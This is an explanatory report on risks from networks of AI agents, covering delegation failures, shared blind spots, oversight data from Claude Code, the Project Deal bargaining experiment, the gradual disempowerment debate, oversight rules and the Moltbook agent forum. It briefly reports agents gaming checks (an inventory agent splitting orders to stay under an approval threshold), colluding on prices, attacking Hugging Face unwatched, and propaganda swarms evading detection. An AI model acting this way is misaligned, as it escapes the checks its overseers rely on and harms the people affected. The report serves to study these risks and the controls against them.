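# Risks of autonomous networks of AI agents: human control, shared blind spots and cultural stagnation

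## What networks of AI agents are, and why they might carry risks of their own

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a message channel. A network of agents is several agents that exchange messages, tasks or content. Some coding assistants already use such networks, with one agent starting several others and giving each a part of the job. Researchers who study these networks argue that they can fail in ways that no agent in them would fail alone. Critics also worry more broadly that people will stop making decisions and that culture will narrow as models take in each other's output.

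An agent works in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps: the model plans what to do, the software around it carries out the action, and the outcome returns to the model as input for the next round. A chatbot that answers one question has no such loop, and neither does a fixed pipeline whose steps a programmer ordered in advance. The report defines two agents as a network if one can affect what the other does or knows, for example through a message or a folder that both read and write. Ten agents that run side by side without any such link are not a network.

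### One request, two delegations

Delegation means passing a task, along with the authority to carry it out, from a person to an agent or from one agent to another. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation divides a job into parts and also transfers responsibility, so it raises the question of who is accountable for the result.

Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example. A contractor asks a company's assistant agent to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney next week, with two nights in a hotel near the venue. The assistant in turn delegates the bookings to a second agent through a plain-text request. The request accurately repeats what the contractor wrote, but it gives no departure airport or class of travel because the contractor never mentioned them. The booking agent assumes what is usually right, that employees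 who travel are executives leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

The error arose in the handoff between the two agents, even though no message was false. It can be fixed there too. If the assistant has to fill in a form, an empty airport field makes the booking agent stop and send a question back. A person could also have caught the error, either by having to approve the ticket before the purchase (being "in the loop") or by watching the bookings go through with the power to cancel them (being "on the loop").

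Longer chains make this harder. Tomašev and his co-authors use a term from management theory, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. In today's models, safety training and system instructions set the limits of that zone, and a request that breaks no firm rule goes through. In a chain A → B → C, B and C can therefore act on a slight misreading by A without questioning it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) also notes that a delegation chain, unlike a paper contract, forms while the software runs, so the system has to keep checking whether the chain behind an action still permits it. One option it describes is to cap the chain's length. If each handover counts as one, a cap of two would have let the contractor's request reach the booking agent and go no further.

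### Common arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a coordinating agent divides the work, assigns the parts to worker agents and assembles what they return. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that the workers generally cannot see the whole task, so a bad division by the coordinator spoils all the work that follows. In another arrangement, agents share a channel with none in charge. They post proposals and build on each other's contributions, which suits open-ended problems but also lets an invented fact gain support as it circulates.

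Agents with different owners can also meet in a market, such as when a buyer's agent bargains with a seller's. Who can impose rules depends on who owns the agents and where they meet. A single owner can inspect and switch off every agent in its network, and several owners can agree on a platform's terms, but on the open internet there may be no common rules. A company can end up in this last situation without noticing, because customers may send agents to use a service it built for humans.

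The word "swarm" is used in different senses. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* uses it for any group of AIs that work together toward a shared goal, including in hospital administration. In a narrower sense it means a large network without fixed central direction. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) is about networks that people build to spread propaganda. One operator could run thousands of invented personas that join online communities, vary their style to escape detection, and test messages on readers around the clock. Readers would mistake a single strategy for many independent opinions. Such a swarm does what its operator intends, so the danger is misuse, and the proposed defences are meant to counter it (detectors for coordinated accounts, persuasion tests before a model's release, an international observatory). The paper is largely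 a forecast. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues concede that field experiments have found modest attitude shifts at most and that Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout, but they expect language models to remove the limits that human labour put on such campaigns.

### The argument for distinct risks

The case that networks carry risks of their own, as the technical reports and the critics make it between them, runs roughly as follows.

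1. People give agents tasks together with the authority to carry them out, and agents pass parts of both to other agents.
2. What an agent does depends on what other agents send it.
3. So the behaviour of a network depends on its links as well as its members, and tests of each member alone can miss a failure of the whole.
4. Agents act faster, and in greater numbers, than people can review.
5. Many agents run on the same few models and share their flaws.
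6. What agents produce becomes input for other agents, and some of it becomes training data for later models.
7. Therefore a network can fail in ways that tests of its members do not reveal, and people may notice too late.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues summarizes as "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) formalizes this claim. Call a property P compositional if a system Π = (π₁, …, πₙ) has P whenever every agent πᵢ has P. The paper proves that safety is not compositional by constructing two agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe as a pair. Similarly, suppose one agent can read confidential files but cannot reach the internet, and another can post to the internet but cannot open the files. Neither can leak anything until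 a channel connects them.

The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not how often they occur. The same paper also notes that anyone who looks at the whole system at once can treat it as one bigger agent, and that nearly everything true of single agents then applies to it. On this view, the mistake is to test the parts but not the whole. That seems right for a network with one owner, but when the agents belong to different owners, there may be nobody who can test the whole network.

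Premise 2 can also count in favour of networks. Agents that vote or average their answers can correct each other's mistakes, as the 2025 Gradient Institute report acknowledges, and Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) say in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that they leave the benefits of networks almost entirely aside. Firms have also long coordinated imperfect people, using audit trails and rules that stop one employee from both requesting and approving a payment. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues recommend extending these practices to agents. They regard three things as new: the speed, the copying of one flaw across every instance of an agent, and the fact that the threat of dismissal does not deter software.

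### Four claims that evidence could test

The conclusion in 7 is too broad to check against data, but it contains four narrower claims. Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, which is a useful filter for all four claims.

The first claim is that people lose control. Evidence for this would be records of people reviewing a smaller share of actions as they delegate more, or trying to stop something too late. Such records alone would not show that networks are the cause, because a single fast agent can also act faster than a person can review. Networks add other obstacles because the record of what happened is scattered across several agents, and the last agent in a chain acts on authority that no person gave it directly. A fair test would hold the volume of work constant and vary the number of agents. Experts disagree about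 how separate this risk is from others. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent suspected that people would lose control through interactions among millions of agents, while another comment described multi-agent systems as more a catalyst for other risks than a risk of their own.

Another claim is that agents put speed or getting attention ahead of what their owners care about. The usual precedent is the 2010 "flash crash", when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated traders bought and sold at high speed. Later studies concluded that these programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. To show the effect in AI agents, an experimenter would give an agent the same instructions with and without rivals, and check whether it cuts more corners or exaggerates more when rivals are present.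 If an agent exaggerates when it works alone because its owner rewards clicks, the fault is a badly chosen target, which is a familiar problem with single agents.

The claim that similar agents share blind spots is about correlated errors, which are mistakes that different agents make on the same cases more often than they would if they erred independently. Suppose five agents each get one case in ten wrong and a majority vote settles the answer. If their errors are independent, the vote is wrong in fewer than one case in a hundred. If all five fail on the same cases, the vote is wrong in one case in ten, so five agents are no more accurate than one. The independent case gives the baseline, or null model, which is the amount of agreement to expect without the effect under study. Without a baseline, agreement means little, since good agents agree mostly because they are right. The extreme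 case is a monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models so alike that they behave as one. This risk easily passes the filter because a lone agent has no second opinion to lose. Agents that talk may also agree because they copy each other, so a clean test requires collecting each agent's answer before it sees the others'.

Finally, critics say that generated content creates a feedback loop, in which a process's output returns as its input. This can happen while models are in use, when one agent's text prompts another, or across generations, when developers train new models on text that older ones wrote. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in the second case. Homogenisation is a broader term for a fall in the variety of outputs across models, people or time. Critics predict that the outcome will be cultural stagnation, in which new cultural work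 becomes less varied and less novel. Researchers often measure this loss of variety with embedding similarity. A program turns each text or image into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar they are. Similarity that keeps rising above the baseline over successive rounds would support the critics' claim.

Such evidence is easy to over-interpret, as a small experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows. GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles repeatedly, and after each round the researchers checked how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. But the prompts asked for a humorous tone or a version for teenagers, which invites omissions, and one model did all the rewriting, so a single agent in a loop could have produced the same decline. To attribute the decline to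 a network, researchers would have to show that exchange among several agents narrows or distorts the material more than a single agent rewriting its own output does. The same report also cites preliminary work suggesting that the worry about training may be overblown.

### Two lists of failures

Hammond and colleagues sort failures into three types, based on the agents' goals and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to cooperate. The researchers trained one model to pull right for emergency vehicles, as American rules require, and another to pull left, as Indian rules require. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training. Because the researchers chose conflicting rules on purpose, the result can't be used to estimate failure rates on real roads, but it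 does show that two agents can each follow a rule and still fail together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In a test where models shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate but should compete. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, though those algorithms were far simpler than current agents.

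Seven risk factors can lead to these failures:

- Information asymmetries: some agents hold information that others lack.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents or their connections changes the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training, competition and users' choices favour undesirable behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to each other enter feedback loops or become unpredictable.
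- Commitment and trust: agents miss joint gains for want of credible promises, or use commitments as threats.
- Emergent agency: a group shows goals or capabilities that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: the network opens new routes of attack.

The Gradient Institute's 2025 list is narrower, because it assumes that one organisation controls every agent. It names six risks, each with an invented example. In a cascading reliability failure, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units as 105K, and the agents after it order materials and book lorries to match. Inter-agent communication failures occur when sender and receiver interpret a message differently. For example, "stable" means "not about to collapse" to an agent that manages a power grid, but "repaired" to one that writes public announcements. Monoculture collapse is the shared blind spot, illustrated by five fraud detectors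 that are built on one base model and all miss the same fraud. Conformity bias leads agents to endorse a peer's error until it looks like a consensus. With a deficient theory of mind, agents misjudge what the others know or will do, so one orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises the price and ends the surge. Mixed motive dynamics arise when the agents' separate targets conflict, as when an inventory agent splits its orders into $9,999 purchases to stay under the approval threshold set by a cash-flow agent.

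Both lists include shared blind spots, but neither has a separate entry for cultural narrowing. Hammond and colleagues mention it only briefly, so support for that claim has to come from other sources.

*New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's summary of the taxonomy from February 2025, says that "the majority of these dynamics have not yet emerged". Networks of advanced agents were still rare then, or ran in controlled places such as automated warehouses, which is why so many of the examples come from simulations and older algorithms. In mid-2026 the Gradient Institute consulted a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups and still found few that connect agents on purpose. The main exceptions were coding tools with worker agents, along with office agents that encounter each other in shared documents and calendars. The typical agent in these companies still did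 work that a person could review afterwards or a program could check. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came out of a developer's own tests, which the consultations did not cover.

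## How closely people supervise agents in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides a first test of whether people lose control as they delegate more. It draws on records of how people use Claude, the company's family of models. Some records come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the company can follow whole sessions. The others are a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which other firms build Claude into their own products. A tool call is one action, such as running a command or sending a message. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data themselves, so Claude classified it, for instance by judging whether a person was involved in a given action.

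### Approvals and interruptions

A turn in Claude Code begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which barely changed over the months of the study. Only the very longest turns grew. The length that one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. Anthropic thinks the rise came partly from users learning to trust the tool, because it was smooth and did not jump when new models came out.

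Turn length is a rough measure of how much people leave to an agent, but it can be misleading for networks. An agent that hands parts of a job to several others finishes sooner, so its turns get shorter even though more work goes unchecked in each one.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can switch this off, and do so more often as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

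This makes sense given how users can stop an action. With manual approval, a user who dislikes a proposed command can refuse it and has little reason to interrupt the agent mid-turn. When approval is automatic, the user has to interrupt the agent to correct it. Someone who used to reject three commands in an afternoon and now interrupts three times has moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, but still corrects the agent just as often. Anthropic interprets its data this way and concludes that good oversight means being in a position to step in when it matters.

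That is plausible, but the same figures also fit a partial loss of control. If new users refuse many commands, the refusals that disappear could easily outnumber the interruptions that replace them. An interruption rate of 9% also doesn't show how closely users were following the other 91% of turns. The reasons for interrupting don't settle the question either. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much, but some users stopped it only because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. A better measure of control would be how many of an agent's mistakes the user catches before they do damage, which can't be worked out from an interruption rate.

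The pattern is different inside Anthropic. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. It would be good news if people intervened less because the agent failed less. However, Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and Anthropic employees are not typical users.

Agents now initiate some of the checking themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupt it. In 35% of these stops it asks the user to choose between approaches, and in 11% it asks for approval before acting. This helps only when the model recognizes that it is unsure. In the Gradient Institute's hypothetical travel example, the booking agent assumed a departure airport and so didn't ask the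 user about it.

### Beyond one coding tool

In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. Human involvement appeared to fall from 87% for minimal-complexity tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% for high-complexity ones, such as writing a compiler. Both of these last figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement when no person was directing the agent.

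This sample's main weakness for studying networks is that Anthropic can't link separate API calls into sessions. If one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, their actions appear as unrelated calls, which don't show whether the person who approved the first step knew about the last. A customer might also review everything afterwards in a system that Anthropic doesn't see.

Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, which is unusually easy to supervise from a distance because people can run and test code before release. In law or medicine, checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it, so a lawyer who stops approving each step may give up more oversight than a programmer who does the same.

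A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that average use is 20 hours a week and that the share of projects with signs of coding agents on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025. If the link between experience and automatic approval holds, this much use should raise the overall share of actions taken without human approval, though newcomers may offset some or all of the increase.

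### Project Deal: agents that bargain unsupervised

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees gave up the ability to interrupt their agents, which Claude Code's users have. For one week in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold the employees' belongings in the company's office chat system. Each employee received a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what to sell, what to buy, at what prices and in what style. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees. Anthropic notes that this isn't how anyone should deploy agents in the real world.

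The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Most of the employees were pleased, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Four markets ran at the same time, and only one market's deals counted. In that market and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the remaining two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, without knowing it. This random assignment let the researchers compare results for the same person, and often the same object, with a strong agent and a weak one.

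People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. On average across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike went for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus sold it to the same buyer. The participants' own instructions mattered far less. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or, once the researchers allowed for higher asking prices, on what they sold for.

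The employees on the losing side mostly did not notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals made by Haiku at 4.06 and those made by Opus at 4.05, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as the fair middle. They also ranked their results from the four markets before learning which agent was which. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

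A sample of 28 could miss a real preference, though, and the stakes were small. Participants sold and bought just under three items each per market, so the price gaps add up to perhaps $15 per person, a difference few people would look hard for. Still, the experiment shows why it is hard to supervise an agent by its results. The researchers could see that $38 was a poor price for the bike because they had a second sale to compare it with, but an owner whose agent sells a bike once has no such comparison.

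### The gradual disempowerment argument

A programmer who stops approving an AI agent's commands gives up very little control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in six steps that many small handovers like this across a society could lead to a permanent loss of human influence, even if no AI rebels or seizes anything.

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
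2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought. A government that depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers can't ignore them for long.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
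5. Losses in one area deepen losses in another. Economic power shapes politics and culture, for example, and culture shapes what people buy and vote for.
6. The combined loss could become irreversible, which would be an existential catastrophe even if it took decades and nobody intended it.

A firm that reviews each of its AI's decisions is slower than a rival that doesn't, so competition gives it a reason to stop. In some experimental markets, agents gain just by replying first. People may therefore hand over decisions they would rather keep.

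*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, objects that handing decisions to AI needn't be bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that AI which truly shared their aims could increase their effective control over events, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a mistake. Defenders of the disempowerment argument ask whose aims the AI would share. They expect the AI in a ministry to serve the ministry, with the minister signing what it produces, much as His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the name of a king who has no real say in them.

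Critics find the comparison with kings unconvincing, because English and French kings lost their power in civil wars and revolutions, which were obvious to them at the time. They also doubt that today's powerful people would lose power without resisting. Shareholders, directors and politicians want to keep their positions, can ask AI how to do so, and can vote down arrangements that would sideline them. On this view, selfishness is enough to keep some humans in charge without large-scale coordination, though perhaps only a few.

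The reply to this is a thought experiment about two rival teams of people and AIs. One tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. The other tells its AI to do the same, on condition that the humans stay in charge. If the condition puts the second team at any disadvantage and only the stronger team survives, the first team wins, and its humans no longer make the decisions. The argument's weak point is its assumption that only one team survives. Firms with somewhat higher costs often stay in business for decades, and a team that kept its humans in charge might likewise hold on to a smaller share. Much of the dispute depends on how harsh competition will be, which neither side has measured.

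Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedback in scenarios of gradual disempowerment makes matters worse, whereas real societies also push back. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and demand laws, and they may do so because of what they expect from AI, well before it arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which the belief that a bank will fail makes it fail. In his account, these reactions could include major social conflict, but they make a smooth loss of human power less likely. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* likewise asks why people could not deal with the problems as they emerge.

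Both objections depend on people noticing in time. Project Deal gives a small reason to doubt that they will, and a larger dataset gives another. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant was displacing the user's own judgement, for example by writing an emotionally important message that the user appeared to send word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the potential for disempowerment grew over time, and users gave higher ratings to the conversations where it was greater. Two of the paper's four authors also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, though the low rate of severe cases does little to support their thesis.

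The usage data bear mainly on a small part of step 3. They show that people check fewer individual actions as they get used to an agent, mostly in programming, but not that these people have less say over the resulting software, let alone over a government. The ratings in the study by Sharma and colleagues are relevant to step 4, because a company that trained its models to please users could reward behaviour that weakens those users. Steps 5 and 6 concern whole societies over many years, so records of coding sessions or chats can't test them.

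The data also don't show that competition makes people stop checking. Claude Code's users may turn off approvals because repeatedly clicking "yes" is tedious. Researchers could test for competitive pressure by measuring whether firms in crowded markets drop their checks sooner than firms with few rivals.

### What rules ask of the person in charge

Whether a duty of oversight can work depends a lot on speed. Suppose ten agents each take an action every two seconds, and a person needs 20 seconds to read and judge one action. In those 20 seconds the agents take 100 actions. Requiring the person to approve every action would slow the network to a hundredth of its speed, while a person who only watches could read just one action in 100.

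Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action an agent takes, arguing that this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents that such a rule would slow down, but the advice is reasonable, because a person who has to approve hundreds of actions an hour will probably stop reading them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly avoids this trap. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, resist trusting it too much, override its output and halt it with a stop button or something similar. A person on the loop can do all of this. The article requires prior approval only for remote biometric identification, where two people must generally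 confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

A stop button limits the damage from ten fast agents but comes too late to prevent their first hundred actions. That is tolerable if someone can undo those actions, but not if the agents have sent money abroad or deleted the only copy of a file. A company would struggle to call oversight effective in those cases. Article 14 also has no specific provision for several agents with different owners, where pressing one button stops only one of them. Many everyday agents, including most coding assistants, fall outside the high-risk category.

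Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is voluntary and more specific about agents. It advises companies to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can reach, and to require a person's approval at certain checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. This approach works much better when agents act quickly. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's API sample, the ten agents would produce one such action every 25 seconds. A person who needs 20 seconds to review each one could just about keep up if they took no breaks.

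It is hard to decide which actions should go to the checkpoint. Many small, reversible steps can add up to an irreversible result, and an agent can learn to stay below a threshold, like the hypothetical inventory agent that split its orders into purchases of $9,999. Separate checkpoints for each agent, like separate tests, can also miss harm that arises between agents. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, told the US standards agency NIST that monitoring agents one at a time cannot detect such harm, but that claim is too strong if the monitors share information.

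Some people have concluded that software has to supervise agents. In an opinion piece on Mondaq, a site for legal and business commentary, one writer withdraws his earlier advice to keep a human in the loop, at least for complex agents whose errors have serious consequences. He proposes that other software monitor these agents and translate what they do into warnings a person can act on. He reports encouraging results with language models that check other language models, but thinks the tools as a whole are at least a year from being good enough. Until then, he advises most companies to stick to simpler uses.

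*Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a 2026 Cooperative AI Foundation memo from a workshop held with the Brookings Institution, is the only one of the three documents written specifically for networks. It recommends standard identifiers for agents, tests of how agents behave with one another, continuous monitoring, incident reports, and incentives such as liability and insurance. The monitoring would include automated containment that responds as fast as the agents act. Such a system could halt all ten agents in the example before a person had finished reading the first warning. It might also have helped in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and no one was watching in time to stop them.

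Automated containment is fast enough because it doesn't wait for a person to decide. People would set the limits beforehand and investigate afterwards. If the limits are too tight, the system will keep halting useful work and companies will be tempted to loosen them. A monitor built on the same model as the agents may also overlook the same problems. Kulveit and colleagues regard mandatory human oversight as a stopgap because the pressure to hand over decisions remains after the rule is in place. A law that binds every firm in a market removes the advantage of skipping the checks there, but firms in countries without such a law keep that advantage.

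## Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

Moltbook is an online forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, while people can officially only read. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026 and modeled it on Reddit, with communities called "submolts" for separate topics. Agents with thousands of different owners met there without a common task, unlike the agents in Project Deal, which had goods to trade. Commentators soon cited the site as evidence that machine intelligence was emerging on its own. Researchers have since spent much of their effort trying to determine which posts the agents produced without a person telling them to.

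### How agents joined and what went viral

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on the owner's computer and lets a language model use messaging apps and other tools. The owner gives the agent a sign-up link, and the agent installs Moltbook's instructions. OpenClaw's scheduler, the "heartbeat", wakes the agent at regular intervals to work through a checklist. At launch, agents visited Moltbook at intervals of four hours or more. On each visit, the agent read the feed, decided whether to post or comment, and went dormant. A separate file defined the agent's personality, and Moltbook's instructions included suggested topics, such as something the agent had helped its "human" with that day.

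People soon shared screenshots of posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness, declared humanity obsolete or proposed a private language. Some agents announced a religion called Crustafarianism, based on lobsters and moulting. Elon Musk saw Moltbook as "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, was also impressed at first but later called the site "a dumpster fire", according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*.

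Schlicht had left much of the site to software. He told reporters that he wrote none of its code, and Mediafax's *Moltbook* quotes him as saying that his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg, welcomed users and deleted spam, and that he did none of this himself. On 31 January the site went offline because its database was open to anyone. The exposed data included 1.5 million agent keys, and anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent.

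The security firm Wiz, which found the flaw, also counted roughly 17,000 human accounts behind the agents, or 88 agents per account, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). People could register any number of agents. Security researcher Gal Nagli claimed to have created 500,000 accounts using a single agent, the Russian outlet Afisha Daily reported in *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*.

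The number of owners is still uncertain. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found 106,916 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, linked to agent profiles by March, almost all with only one agent each. Wiz, by contrast, counted registrations from the first days, most of which probably never posted. One person can also open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had neither a description nor a picture of their own.

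Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, and Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined the company's Superintelligence Labs. The site was still running in early October but was much quieter. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) report in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* that the number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen to less than a tenth of that. The remaining agents wrote about 10,000 posts a day, and only a few dozen new agents joined daily.

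### Li's timing test

Li uses the heartbeat to separate autonomous posts from posts that a person prompted. An agent on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person may prompt an agent several times in an afternoon and then not at all overnight. Li measures this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the mean gap. Two invented agents with five posts each show how it works.

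| | Times of posts | Gaps in hours | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 00:00, 04:30, 09:00, 13:30, 20:00 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 6.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Agent B | 13:00, 14:00, 15:00, 16:00, 09:00 next day | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |

Agents A and B both post every five hours on average. Agent A's gaps differ from that mean by −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5 hours. The squares of these differences add up to 3. Dividing by three, one less than the number of gaps, gives 1, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 1 hour. Agent B's gaps differ from the mean by −4, −4, −4 and 12 hours. Their squares add up to 192, and dividing by three gives 64, so the standard deviation is 8 hours. Only Agent A appears to follow a schedule.

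Li treats a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. The data cover 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over the site's first 14 days. Only 9,838 agents had the five posts the method requires. It classified 15.3% of these agents as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear.

Li then searched for keywords to find the first post on each of six viral themes. For each theme, Li checked the timing of the account that posted first and compared how common the theme was before the shutdown and after the site reopened.

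| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in the theme's share | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | irregular | 2.5-fold | probably human |
| Crustafarianism | irregular | 2.9-fold | probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | irregular | 2.5-fold | probably human |
| Hostility to humans | unclear (0.88) | 7.2-fold | probably human |
| "My human" stories | unknown | 3.9-fold | suggested by the site |
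| Secret languages | unknown | 1.6-fold | mixed |

No theme began with a clearly autonomous account, but a keyword search is a crude way to find the origin of an idea. The keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, which may have had no influence on the viral posts. The falls are also hard to interpret, because interest in a novelty fades anyway and casual conversation dropped by 60% over the same period. One owner said that his agent had invented the religion Crustafarianism while he slept. Li thinks the founding post's absurd humour suggests a human wrote it, but language models can also write absurd humour.

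The evidence of manipulation is stronger in the comments. Four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 32% of the comments that Li collected from the early period (131,399 of 405,707), nearly all on 5 February. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four, but their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which could mean several operators.

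The 32% is a share of the comments Li collected, and the full collection holds only about one in nine of the comments posted in the 14 days. Still, flooding on this scale continued. De Marzo and colleagues found that by October, posts hit by spam made up 0.8% of all posts but had attracted about half of all the comments they stored. This resembles the threat of a single operator posing as a crowd, though here much of the audience was also software.

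### How far to trust the timing

Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on, so it needs indirect support, which two other signals failed to provide. Timing had no significant association with promotional language and similar markers in the posts, or with features of the owners' X accounts, such as having no followers. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was 0.04 in both cases. Li argues that the three signals capture different forms of human influence, but they might also fail to match because irregular timing is a poor sign of human influence.

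That leaves the shutdown as the main test. When Moltbook reopened on 3 February, every agent needed new login credentials. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li compares with 36.9% "overall". But elsewhere in the paper Li gives the overall share as 54.8%, and does not explain the lower figure. It may come from an earlier ten-day version of the study, since Li notes that preliminary analyses gave a lower human-influenced share. Against 54.8%, the difference shrinks from 51 percentage points to 33, which is still large.

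Li also gives two contradictory explanations for the difference. In one passage, Li writes that human-run agents return first because the others have to wait for their owners to notice the outage. In another, Li writes that scheduled agents return first because they need no manual setup, and cites an autonomous rate of 47.9% for 3–6 February. The two percentages could both be right, since they cover different periods. The dates are inconsistent too. Li describes a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. Li also counts 101 comments from the four spam accounts on 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline.

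The shutdown may have created some of the irregularity. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, except for one 44-hour gap while the site is down. With 20 normal gaps and one long one, its coefficient is about 1.5, so it counts as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second, but not the gap caused by the shutdown. Any agent that posted both before and after the shutdown has such a gap, which may partly explain the high share of irregular authors among those who came back quickly.

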